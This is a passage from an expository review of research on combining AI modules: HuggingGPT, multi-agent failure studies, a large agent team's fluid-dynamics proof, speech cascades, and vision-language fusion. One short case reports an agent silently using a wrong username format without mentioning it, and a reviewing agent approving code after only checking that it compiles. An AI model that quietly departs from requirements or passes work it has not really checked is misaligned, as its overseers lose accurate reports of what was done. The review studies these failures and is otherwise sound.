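HuggingGPT (2023) joined more systems than either of these. Researchers at Zhejiang University and Microsoft connected ChatGPT to Hugging Face, a website where people share trained models, many of them for a single task. One of their examples was a request for a picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose as a boy in a photograph, followed by a spoken description of the new picture. The main steps were as follows:

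1. ChatGPT turned the request into a list of tasks in a fixed format: find the boy's pose, generate a picture from the pose and the words "a girl is reading a book", describe the picture in writing, and turn the description into speech. Each entry gave the earlier results that it depended on.
2. For each task, the system looked up models of the right type and gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the most popular ones. ChatGPT chose one.
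3. The system ran the models in order. The pose went to the picture generator, the picture to the captioning model and the caption to the speech model.
4. ChatGPT received a written record of the results and composed a reply.

ChatGPT had no access to either picture. If the girl was standing in hers when the boy was lying down in his, ChatGPT could detect the mismatch only if another model described it in text. Each step also added delay, and a single incorrectly formatted entry could make the plan fail.

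HuggingGPT is close to the kind of assembly critics and supporters disagree about, because many of its modules were truly narrow. Its paper reports that human judges found it fully handled about 63% of 130 requests when the orchestrator was GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and about 16% when it was Vicuna-13b, a smaller open model. The specialised models were the same in both cases, so most of what the assembly could do depended on a broadly trained orchestrator. This supports the objection that an assembly's generality comes from one general part. The narrow modules were still necessary, though, because the orchestrator could not generate images by itself.

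All three systems have been superseded. Leading models take in images and sound directly, and some also produce them, so the picture of the girl no longer requires a chain of separate models. Robotics researchers have moved towards networks that train on images, language and movement together. HuggingGPT's basic method, in which a language model writes structured requests to outside programs, has become common, but those programs are now more often search engines and code interpreters than narrow models that analyze or generate images.

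### How teams of agents fail

By 2025, developers were building teams of language models, each with its own role, instructions and tools. One agent might write a program while another tested it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven popular systems of this kind on more than 200 tasks, with the help of six expert annotators. The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, but these rates can't be used to rank them because they come from different benchmarks. The systems also used models from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, which is old by late 2026.

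The causes of failure are more likely to last than the percentages. Cemri and colleagues identified 14 types of failure in three categories: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking. In one case, a supervising agent told the agent in charge of a phone app to use an email address as the username. The second agent read that the username had to be a phone number, but it used the email address anyway and didn't mention the problem. In another case, a team of agents wrote a chess program, and the reviewing agent approved the code after checking little more than whether it compiled. No agent on the team had checked that the program followed the rules of chess.

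Both of these teams already had the knowledge they needed, but it didn't reach the decision where it mattered. Better connections between agents can help with that. Cemri and colleagues redesigned ChatDev, a simulated software company made of agents, without changing its model. Its success rate on a set of programming tasks rose substantially, from 25% to 40.6%, though it still failed at most of them.

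Parts that share a language can still fail to work together. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system in which a language model first recruits a team by listing its members in a fixed format. With a fairly small model, formatting mistakes caused more than half of the failures on two of three tests. Voss warned about incompatible parts, but some of these runs ended because of a badly formatted list even though the parts were copies of one model.

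More recent studies describe failures that look more like those of a committee. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams of agents estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one team, the agents criticised each other's answers until a minority that had been right gave way. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and later ones turned weak evidence into a confident estimate because none of them checked the earlier findings. A single agent can also be overconfident, but the first failure requires more than one agent.

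Such case studies show how a team can fail but give little evidence of how often. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for instance, deliberately examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Successful teams might interrupt, repeat and misunderstand each other just as much. To find out whether working in a team causes the failures, researchers need to compare teams with a single agent on the same tasks.

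### Teams against single agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with teams of agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. They gave single agents and teams the same tools and prompts and aimed to match their computing budgets. They tried four ways of organising a team. In the simplest, the agents worked alone and a program combined their answers without comparing them. In the other three, the agents reported to an orchestrator, debated among themselves, or did both.

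The worst results came from a test of planning in Minecraft. Single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time and teams only 17% to 34.6%, a relative drop of 39% to 70%. To make a diorite wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A team with an orchestrator split this task among three agents. One looked up the recipe, which takes a single step, another checked the inventory, which all of them could already see, and the third made the wall. Their discussion used up much of the small budget of about 4,800 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt.

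The best results in Kim and colleagues' experiment came from financial analysis, where single agents scored 34.9% and teams with an orchestrator scored 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. The single agent had every tool, so different tools don't explain the team's success here, though they might in Tomašev and colleagues' example of a financial report. One agent followed up news and company filings in sequence and ran out of room, whereas several could look into regulation, filings and operations at the same time.

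An intelligent orchestrator helped, but most of the gain came from dividing the work among several agents. Teams whose members worked alone, with a program merely combining their answers, still did 57% better than a single agent. Kim and colleagues also combined strong and weak models in one team on a web-browsing test. In all three model families, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator leading strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% for a team made up entirely of strong models.

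These results suggest that an assembly's ability need not lie mainly in the orchestrator. But the workers were also general language models, so the generality had only moved to another part of the system. In HuggingGPT, where many of the workers were narrow, using a weaker orchestrator greatly reduced performance.

Across all the tests, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but some did much better and others much worse. Kim and colleagues suggest that teams stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. That is plausible, since a better agent leaves less to improve, but the evidence for the exact threshold is limited. With only six benchmarks, the effect was no longer statistically significant under their strictest check. The reported 17.2-fold growth in mistakes when agents work without checking one another is an estimate of extra work based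 on the agents' logs. Error rates in the final results were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as for single agents.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Kim and colleagues also warned that larger teams might face a fundamental barrier. In their data, the number of reasoning steps grew faster than the number of agents. A single agent took about seven steps, and they predicted a team of ten would take about 157. They expected that if the total budget was fixed, each agent's share would become too small for good reasoning once a team had more than three or four members.

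In September 2026, a much larger team solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents proved it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof took them about 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours turning it into a form that a computer could check.

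The warning about fixed budgets does not apply to this effort, because OpenAI did not fix the budget. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens to solve the problem. If the winning group had produced all of them, each agent would have used about 13 million, compared with the 4,800 that a whole team had in Kim and colleagues' tests. The agents also sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens, which is about the length of a short novel, so they did a great deal of thinking between messages.

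The problem probably suited a large team because different groups could pursue different ideas at the same time, and only one had to succeed. A proof can also be checked, which makes it easier to tell good ideas from wrong ones stated confidently. In Minecraft, by contrast, the steps had to happen in order, and extra agents mostly added conversation.

People did some of the coordination. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, so that some tried to prove that flows stay smooth while others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents unexpectedly solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to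 the others. The group that found the proof received this kind of guidance.

Giving the agents the Euler solution was similar to giving Gick and Holyoak's students the hint. People noticed that the earlier result was relevant, and the agents worked out how to use it. This is transfer between closely related problems. OpenAI reported no comparison with a group that lacked the solution, so it is unknown how much the solution helped.

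The origin of the method is disputed. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the same problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, accused OpenAI of learning about their progress and adopting their method. OpenAI denied this and said that its model had solved the Euler problem by entirely different means, although its method for Navier–Stokes was similar to theirs. The dispute affects how much of the idea can be credited to the agents, but not the validity of the proof.

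OpenAI's result shows that a very large team of agents can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. It does not show how much working as a team added to what the model could do alone, because OpenAI reported no attempt with the same budget by one agent, or by 10,000 agents that could not communicate. OpenAI also switched to a further-trained version of the model during the effort, so even day-to-day progress could have come from better agents rather than better teamwork.

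None of these recent teams combined narrow systems. All the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem ran on one internal model, so they started with a shared representation, which a speech recogniser and an arm controller lack. Large teams are therefore poor evidence that specialists can be combined into a generalist, though they are good evidence for dividing a task among generalists.

Kim and colleagues ran a small test of variety, using 13 mixtures of different models on the web-browsing test. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, but most of that gain seemed to come from the stronger member. All of these models were general, though, and differed more in strength than in what they had learned. Kim and colleagues did not test teams of models with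 extra training in different domains, which they leave for future work.

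## Speech: separate modules against one model

Speech is a good area for comparing combined modules with a more unified design, because engineers build voice systems both ways. In a cascade, a speech recogniser turns sound into a transcript, a language model writes an answer to it, and a third module may speak the answer aloud. ChatGPT's first voice mode worked this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). A speech model instead takes in the sound itself.

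According to *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025), a typical speech model uses a trained adapter to connect an audio encoder, often taken from an existing speech recogniser, to an existing language model. The adapter passes on long lists of numbers instead of words. Comparing such a model with separate modules therefore mostly tests the value of passing more information between the parts than text carries. It is weaker evidence about learning speech and language together from the start.

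### Acoustic surplus

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, measures what a transcript leaves out with a quantity called acoustic surplus:

acoustic surplus = I(A;Y) − I(T;Y)

A is the sound, T is the transcript and Y is the right answer. The surplus is how many more bits of information about the answer the sound carries than the transcript does. If the recogniser works only from the sound, the surplus cannot be negative, by the data-processing inequality.

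Suppose a speaker who says "That went well" is equally likely to be sincere or sarcastic. Knowing which takes one bit of information. If the tone always reveals which and the words never do, the surplus of information in the tone over the words is one bit. The surplus is close to zero when somebody asks the household robot to fetch a cup.

Billa hypothesizes that when the surplus is close to zero, a speech model and a cascade built on the same language model will give the same answers, including the same wrong answers, to the same questions. This does not follow from the definition alone, since two people can read the same transcript and draw different conclusions. The hypothesis also requires the speech model to work internally much like a cascade, by recovering the words and then reasoning about them.

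### The same mistakes

The speech model and the cascade have to use the same language model because it does most of the reasoning. Qwen2-Audio, for example, contains the language model Qwen2-7B. If its answers differed from those of a cascade built on the newer Qwen2.5-7B, nobody could tell whether the difference came from how the systems handle sound or from the change of language model. Billa therefore took three open speech models and paired the recogniser Whisper with the language model inside each. For Ultravox, a speech model built on Llama 3.1, matching the language models raised agreement with the cascade on commonsense questions from 0.65 to 0.78.

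These figures are Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If two systems sort stories into four topics and would agree on 25% of them by chance, a kappa of 0.93 means they agree on about 95% of the stories.

In some of the tests, synthetic voices read out material that should be answerable from the words alone. In others, the systems had to recognise emotion or sarcasm in clips from television shows.

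| Task | Ultravox and its cascade (kappa) | Qwen2-Audio and its cascade (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Positive or negative opinion | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Emotion | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Sarcasm | 0.55 | 0.05 |

When Ultravox and its cascade both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong topics. The transcript was correct in 81% of these joint errors, so the language model was at fault. For example, both systems filed a story about iTunes selling a charity single under business instead of science and technology. They also shared recognition errors. In a question about a mountie at a subway, "mountie" became "Amante", which removed the clue to Canada, and both answered New York instead of Toronto.

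Qwen2-Audio is a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis. It often disagreed with its cascade even where the words were enough, and matching the language models lowered agreement about opinions from 0.62 to 0.54. But these differences did not make it better, as it detected sarcasm correctly only 52.8% of the time, barely above chance.

The three open speech models scored between 30% and 44% on emotion, while the strongest cascade scored 52% without access to tone of voice. That cascade used a different language model, which may explain part of the gap. Words also convey a good deal of emotion. According to *ParaS2S* (2025), speech models often respond with apparent empathy because they infer feelings from the wording, so a fair test needs sentences that could be said in any mood.

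Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did better. On clean audio it beat the strongest cascade on opinions, commonsense questions, trivia and sarcasm, though not on news topics. Billa could not build a matched cascade for it, because its language model is not public, so part of the lead may come from better reasoning. When a babble of other voices was as loud as the speaker, Gemini's accuracy on opinions fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, and its lead of 2.0 percentage points over the cascade became a deficit of 5.6. Missing information can't explain this, since Gemini had the sound itself. The cascade's specialised speech module, Whisper, had trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio and was probably better at picking words out of noise.

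### Erasing the words

Billa also tested whether speech models need an internal version of the text. At each layer, a model's state is a list of about 4,000 numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with that many dimensions. Billa applied a method called LEACE at nine layers at once. It finds the directions in this space that best predict some property, here the first word of the recording, and removes them while the model is running.

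Accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.3% on every task for both Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. As a control, Billa removed the same number of directions at random. Ultravox's accuracy then fell by only 4 points on news topics and 1.5 on opinions, but by 12 on commonsense questions.

The control shows that the erased directions mattered more than most, but a score of zero is suspicious because guessing would get about 25% of the news topics and half of the opinions right. The erasure must have stopped the models from producing usable answers, perhaps because it continued while they were generating them. A narrower erasure, aimed at the sequence of letters, left Ultravox with 64% on opinions and 45% on commonsense questions. Ultravox clearly depends on text-like information, but the drop to zero makes the evidence look more specific than it is.

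A gentler experiment is more convincing for one task, classifying news by topic. Billa took the words that Ultravox's last layer came closest to producing as it processed a recording, and gave them to a separate copy of Llama as if they were a transcript. Only about a third of these words appeared in the real transcript, but the copy still agreed closely with Ultravox about news topics (kappa 0.94), since a few words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify the topic. They agreed much less about opinions (kappa 0.14), where one missing "not" can reverse the answer.

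### Having the sound and using it

Billa's models were old by late 2026. *Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19 open models on 92 tasks. One measure compares a model's accuracy on the original recording with its accuracy on a synthetic voice reading the transcript. The synthetic version keeps the words but replaces the speaker's voice and tone.

The original recording made almost no difference to accuracy on tasks about words. On questions about the recording as a whole, such as who is speaking or what mood they are in, it raised Gemini's accuracy by 27.7 points and that of the open models by 9.8 on average. On patterns within the recording, such as which word the speaker stressed, the gains were 26.4 points for Gemini and 3.1 for the open models. A leading speech model can therefore now do a good deal that can't be done from a plain transcript.

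The open models often had the information but did not use it. Peng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on an early layer of one, Gemma-4 12B, to judge which of two stretches of speech had the higher pitch. The classifier was right 97.9% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 49.4% of the time, no better than chance. Passing more information between modules doesn't help much if the receiving module has not learned to use it.

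Training can fix this. Peng and colleagues trained small add-ons to another open model, Qwen2.5-Omni, on 219 hours of audio. The model's accuracy on speech patterns such as stress rose from 34.0% to 78.4%, slightly above Gemini's. A cascade would need an extra module to mark stressed words, because a plain transcript leaves stress out.

*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides weak evidence of transfer. It compares Qwen2-Audio, which produces only text, with Qwen2.5-Omni, which has a nearly identical audio encoder but also learned to produce speech. When asked to describe the tone of a recording, Qwen2-Audio recognised whispering 1% of the time and Qwen2.5-Omni 94%. Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference to the speech training. If they are right, learning to produce speech helped the model use tone when listening, which is the kind of benefit critics of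 assembly expect from joint training. But Qwen2.5-Omni is also a newer model with different training data, so this is not a controlled test.

### Taking turns

In conversation, timing matters as well as tone. A cascade usually relies on a separate turn detector to determine when the other person has finished. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that the detector cuts the speaker off if it triggers too early and makes the reply seem slow if it triggers too late. OpenAI's GPT-Live avoids this problem by processing incoming sound continuously, even while it is speaking.

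Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) tested 12 voice agents in *EVA-Bench* on simulated calls to airlines and to personnel and IT departments. On a scale from 0 to 1, the seven cascades scored between 0.28 and 0.58 for turn-taking, and the three systems that used a single speech-to-speech model scored 0.82 or 0.83. Yet the best of each kind completed the same share of tasks, about 74%. The cascades' transcripts kept enough information for tasks such as rebooking a flight, but too little for good turn-taking.

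A smaller experiment shows how bad timing can also produce the wrong result. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which two cascades and GPT-Live negotiated freight prices with recordings of one speaker. The typical wait for an answer was similar, at 2.6 and 3.1 seconds for the cascades and 2.4 for GPT-Live. But the cascades got about 13% of spoken amounts wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-Live. When the speaker said "ok" while the agent was talking, meaning only "I'm listening", the cascades recorded a deal in five of 30 calls, and GPT-Live in none of 15.

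All three systems ran with default settings, and better engineering can remove some of these faults. *DuplexCascade* (2026) describes a cascade in which the language model controls when to speak, with no separate turn detector. This cascade had the best average turn-taking accuracy of the open systems in the paper's comparison.

GPT-Live is also partly an assembly, since it handles the conversation and passes harder questions to a separate model. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), GPT-Live-1 paired with the text model GPT-6 Astra came first on a benchmark of voice agents. As acoustic surplus would suggest, one model handles the sound where tone and timing matter, and another takes over where the words are enough.

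### Translating speech

Translation is a harder test of the transcript because nearly every word affects the meaning. Papi and colleagues compared 12 cascades, six speech models and four older systems that translate speech directly, across 13 language pairs. The cascades were the most reliable overall, though the two best speech models, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, matched or beat them in several settings.

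Cascades have succeeded partly because recordings paired with translations are scarce, while a recogniser can learn from ordinary transcripts and a language model from ordinary text. That advantage may not last. *Revisiting Direct Speech-to-Text Translation with Speech LLMs* (2025) reports that as the supply of translated recordings grows, direct translation improves more steadily than transcribing first and then translating within the same model. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), Qwen3-Omni scored 0.880 for translation quality into English, slightly ahead of two cascades at 0.861 and 0.852. Cascades also do worse where recognition is poor. For Nigerian languages, *NaijaS2ST* (2026) reports that the best direct systems and Gemini 3.1 beat a cascade whose transcription errors carried over into the translation.

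Papi and colleagues found the reverse of Billa's result on noise. Nearly all their speech models, including Qwen2-Audio, held up at least as well as the cascades. In noise, the recognisers often output words that nobody had said, and the language models had no access to the audio that would have revealed the errors. The results probably differ because the tasks did. A badly damaged transcript can still show that a story is about football, but a translation of that transcript will be wrong. Bogavelli and colleagues' tasks also depended on exact details, such as confirmation codes. When they added café noise and a French accent, the cascades' completion rate fell by 19 points on average, while that of the single-model systems fell by less than five.

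### Known tasks and new ones

Separate modules perform nearly as well as one model when the interface between them preserves the information the task needs, and they can do better with a strong specialised recogniser. They do worse when a task depends on tone, timing or a single digit that is missing from the transcript. This supports the claim that separate modules can perform many tasks well, including some that people once expected to require one model.

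These experiments measured how well each design performed on tasks that researchers had chosen, not how quickly it learns a new one. Peng and colleagues came closest to testing that, but their training used the question formats of 34 of the task types they were trying to improve. The training also penalised changes to the models' answers about words, to protect what the models could already do, so it could not show whether learning about tone makes a model better at language.

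## Vision and language: training together or joining later

Many systems that answer questions about pictures have the same design as the speech models. In this approach, called late fusion, engineers connect a language model already trained on text to a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into lists of numbers. They then continue training on images paired with text. In early fusion, a network trains on a mixture of images and text from the beginning. Because late fusion is closer to assembly and early fusion is joint training, comparing them should help show what a system gains from training on its domains together from the start.

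In a typical late-fusion system, the encoder divides the image into small squares and produces a vector for each. A small connector converts these vectors to the length the language model uses for words, and the language model processes the results as if they were part of the text. The connector can be as simple as a matrix, a grid of numbers. If the encoder's vectors contain 1,000 numbers and the language model's contain 4,000, the matrix has four million values, while the language model may have billions.

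*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which a single matrix connecting an image encoder to a language model was enough for the language model to caption images and answer questions about them, although the two networks had been trained separately. A matrix can rotate, stretch or flatten the whole arrangement of the encoder's vectors, but it can't freely move one object's vector without affecting others. It is therefore likely to work well only if both networks already arrange objects in a similar way.

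### Why two networks might agree

Huh and colleagues propose that large networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one representation of the world. The name comes from Plato, who compared what people perceive to shadows cast by a truer reality. To test the idea, they gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, and checked whether the two kinds of model agreed about which items were similar:

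agreement = (nearest neighbours in common) / k

Suppose k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, is 10, and one image shows a spider in a bath. We use the vision model's vectors to find the ten images nearest to it, and the language model's vectors to find the ten captions nearest to its caption. If three of those captions belong to any of those ten images, the agreement for this item is 0.3. With 1,024 images, chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models, though the highest score was only about 0.16.

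They also give a mathematical reason to expect agreement. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together. With enough data, the similarity that such a network assigns to them approaches the following value, apart from a constant:

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

The similarity of two events, a and b, can be measured as log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))], where P(a, b) is the probability that both occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If spiders and baths occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the value is log 4. In an idealised world where every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, this value is the same for pictures and sentences, so a network trained only on pictures would learn the same similarities as one trained only on sentences. Using real data, Huh and colleagues worked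 out one arrangement of colours from which ones occur near each other in images, and another from how people use colour words in text. The two were roughly the same, and both resembled human perception.

Real pictures and sentences do not correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues point out that a belief in freedom of speech is hard to photograph. They also limit their argument to systems trained for many tasks, since a program that predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane. A broad vision encoder and a broad language model may be easy to connect because both have learned about much of the same world. The household robot's detector and arm controller have much less in common, so a small connector is less likely to work between them.

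### Broad agreement without fine agreement

With only 1,024 images, two networks can agree because there is little to choose from. If the collection contains only one other car, both will probably pick it as the nearest match for a car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million images, and agreement between vision and language models on the ten nearest matches fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections. When there are many cars, a vision model may choose one photographed from the same angle, while a language model chooses a caption about the same make.

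Agreement between the networks stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues compared each item's nearest 1% of the collection instead of its nearest ten items. The networks therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Information missing from the captions explains only part of this difference, because lengthening them beyond 100 to 250 words improved agreement little.

Another problem is that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance, because they have longer vectors and more layers from which researchers can pick the best match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimated this effect by shuffling the pairs so that images no longer matched their captions. After they corrected for it, most of the evidence that networks were converging on the same overall arrangement disappeared, though agreement about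 near neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that checking ten neighbours out of about a thousand is still a coarse test.

It is also unclear whether agreement keeps growing as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that agreement levelled off among recent models that did well on tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this levelling off to poor captions. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between a language model's score on a knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for Wikipedia's captions. The highest agreement between a language model and a vision model was above 0.3, while two models of the same kind reached about 0.5. Some separately trained pairs agreed more than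 the two halves of CLIP, a system trained to match images with captions. But Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 images and ten neighbours, so the objection about fine detail still applies to their results.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested whether word vectors from a text-only language model also work in networks that process images. For each word, the researchers found the vector that most increased the language model's tendency to produce that word. They rotated this vector and added it to a vision-language model's internal representation of one region of an image, and the model then reported a different object in that region. In an image classifier trained without text, a rotated word vector raised the score of the matching object above almost all others. Rotation preserves the distances between vectors, so these results are good evidence that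 language and vision networks arrange the names of objects in much the same way.

A connector can probably use this broad agreement from the start, which would help a language model tell a spider from a cup. Noticing that one of the spider's legs is under the rim of the glass may take much more training. Engineers might also be able to build parts that are easier to join. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text encoder with 109 million parameters agreed with vision models better than language models 660 times its size did. Learning to predict the next word seems to be an inefficient way to produce this kind of agreement.

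### Does vision need its own part?

*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, a 2025 Apple study by Shukor, Fini and colleagues, compared early and late fusion by training 457 models. It used the terms unusually, because both kinds of model trained on images and text together from scratch. In the late-fusion models, a separate vision encoder processed the image before it reached the main network. In the early-fusion models, squares cut from the image passed through only a single matrix before entering the main network.

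The models had between 300 million and 4 billion active parameters. For each one, Shukor and colleagues measured log loss on predicting the next token, averaged over captions, documents that mix images with text, and plain text. Where C is the amount of computing used in training, the best models of both kinds followed almost the same rule:

loss ∝ C^(−0.049)

Ten times as much computing reduces the loss by about 11% with either early or late fusion. Early fusion was slightly better in small models, but the difference shrank as the models grew. It also trained faster and used less memory. After further training on instructions, early-fusion models with 1.5 billion parameters answered 47.6% of questions about images correctly on average, compared with 46.8% for late fusion. Shukor and colleagues conclude that late fusion has no inherent advantage.

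They also tested mixture-of-experts models, which sent each token to one of eight subnetworks. These models did better than ordinary ones with the same number of active parameters, and their subnetworks came to specialise in images or text, especially in the first and last layers. Performance was worse when the researchers assigned image tokens to one subnetwork and text tokens to another in advance, rather than letting the model learn how to divide them.

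None of this is much evidence about joining networks that have already finished training. In a smaller experiment, Shukor and colleagues compared a model trained from scratch with one that started as a finished language model, already trained on more than two trillion tokens of text. On captions, the model trained from scratch caught up after fewer than 100 billion tokens of images and text. On mixed documents and plain text, they estimate that it might need up to a trillion. They suggest that training from scratch could take less compute overall once the original language model's training is included. But for a developer who already has a language model, that training is already done, and late fusion may well take less additional compute.

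### What images do for text

Adding images to a language model's training could cause negative transfer, making it worse at language. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in early-fusion models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters and no pretrained vision encoder. All the models trained on 250 billion tokens of text, and some also trained on 25, 50 or 75 billion tokens of captioned images and mixed documents.

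Suppose that training on text alone takes 100 units of computing. Adding three image-text tokens for every ten text tokens raises the total to 130 units if the amount of text stays the same. Wu and colleagues estimate that 116.9 units would be enough to reach the same loss on text as text-only training. About 90 of those units would go to text and 27 to image-text data, so the 27 units would replace about 10 units of text.

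| Image-text tokens per 100 text tokens | Extra computing if the amount of text stays the same | Extra computing needed to match the text-only loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 20% | 9.8% |
| 30 | 30% | 16.9% |

The image-text data helped with language, but less than the same amount of training on text alone would have. Captions and mixed documents also contain words, so some of the help may have come from the extra text rather than the images. The estimates assume that loss falls along curves of the same shape whatever the mixture, and reaching the estimated results may require a different size of model.

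Wu and colleagues also found what they consider their best evidence of transfer from images to language. They used tests that describe a maze or map entirely in words and then ask about routes and positions. The largest text-only model scored 35.95%, while the one also trained on 75 billion image-text tokens scored 41.43%. If the images caused the difference, this is far transfer, the kind critics say an assembly of narrow systems cannot have.

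The size of the gain is uncertain because scores varied a lot during training. The text-only model had scored 40.28% shortly before training ended. Averaging the last four measurements for each model gives a gap of about 4 points instead of 5.5. The gap was 9.1 points at 590 million parameters, 0.4 at 874 million and 5.5 at 3 billion, which does not match Wu and colleagues' statement that the benefit increased with model size.

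The model with images had also trained on 30% more tokens in total, and no text-only model received the same amount of extra text. The model with images also gained 5.5 points on a programming test, although photographs are unlikely to teach programming, and lost 4 points on another test of reasoning. Some transfer from images to spatial reasoning is likely, since the models with images did better at most sizes, but a comparison with a text-only model trained on extra text would make the case much stronger.

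### An exchange rate between kinds of data

Huh and colleagues predicted that there should be a "conversion ratio" between images and words, so that a pixel would be worth some number of words for training a language model. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, measured something similar. They trained language models on text for different lengths of time, added captioned images or mixed documents, and recorded how the loss fell. One part of their formula converts all the training data into an effective amount of the kind that the model is trying to predict:

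effective data = tokens of that kind + w × tokens of the other kind

The exchange rate w is 1 if a token of the other kind is as useful as a token of the kind being predicted, and 0 if it is useless. For predicting captions after training on text, w was 0.013, so 100 text tokens helped about as much as 1.3 caption tokens. For predicting mixed documents, w was 1.34.

| Added data | What the model predicts | Worth of 100 added tokens |
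|---|---|---|
| Text | Captions | 1.3 caption tokens |
| Text | Mixed documents | 134 mixed-document tokens |
| Captions | Text | 44 text tokens |
| Mixed documents | Text | 77 text tokens |

If a model trains on 30 billion tokens of text and then on 10 billion tokens of captions, its effective amount of caption data is 10 + 0.013 × 30, or about 10.4 billion tokens. If the 10 billion tokens came from mixed documents instead, the same text would raise the effective amount of mixed-document data to 10 + 1.34 × 30, or about 50 billion tokens.

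Liew and colleagues attribute the contrast to how closely each kind of data resembles ordinary text. A mixed document is a web page with pictures in it, and most of its words can be predicted from the words before them, so a model that has learned to predict web pages has already learned most of what it needs to predict mixed documents. A caption is short, and most of its content depends on the image. A model can learn from text that "a black spider in a white" is likely to be followed by the name of an object, but it needs practice connecting images with words to learn that a particular picture shows a bath.

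Apple's experiment with a finished language model fits this explanation, because the model's head start lasted much longer on mixed documents than on captions. The low rate for captions also does not contradict the evidence that vision and language networks share broad structure. Two networks can share structure and still be hard to use together until their representations are aligned, and the model uses captions to align them.

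The high rate for mixed documents probably reflects near transfer, from text to something that is mostly text. The rate may even exceed 1 because some tokens in a mixed document represent parts of images, which leaves fewer words to learn from. Liew and colleagues found that a model trained from scratch on mixed documents answered questions about scanned pages worse with the page than without it. The model had learned to predict such documents without learning to use their images.

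The rates in the other direction are less extreme. Wu and colleagues' figures imply that computing used on image-text data was worth 0.37 to 0.50 times as much as computing used on text, roughly in line with the 0.44 for captions. But the two studies calculated their rates differently. Liew and colleagues' exchange rate leaves out the harm that captions can do to a model's language, which their formula treats separately.

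### When to add the images

That separate part of the formula describes competition between the two kinds of data. If R is the share of captions in the mixture, the fraction of the full effect that a model eventually shows is

kR / (kR + 1 − R)

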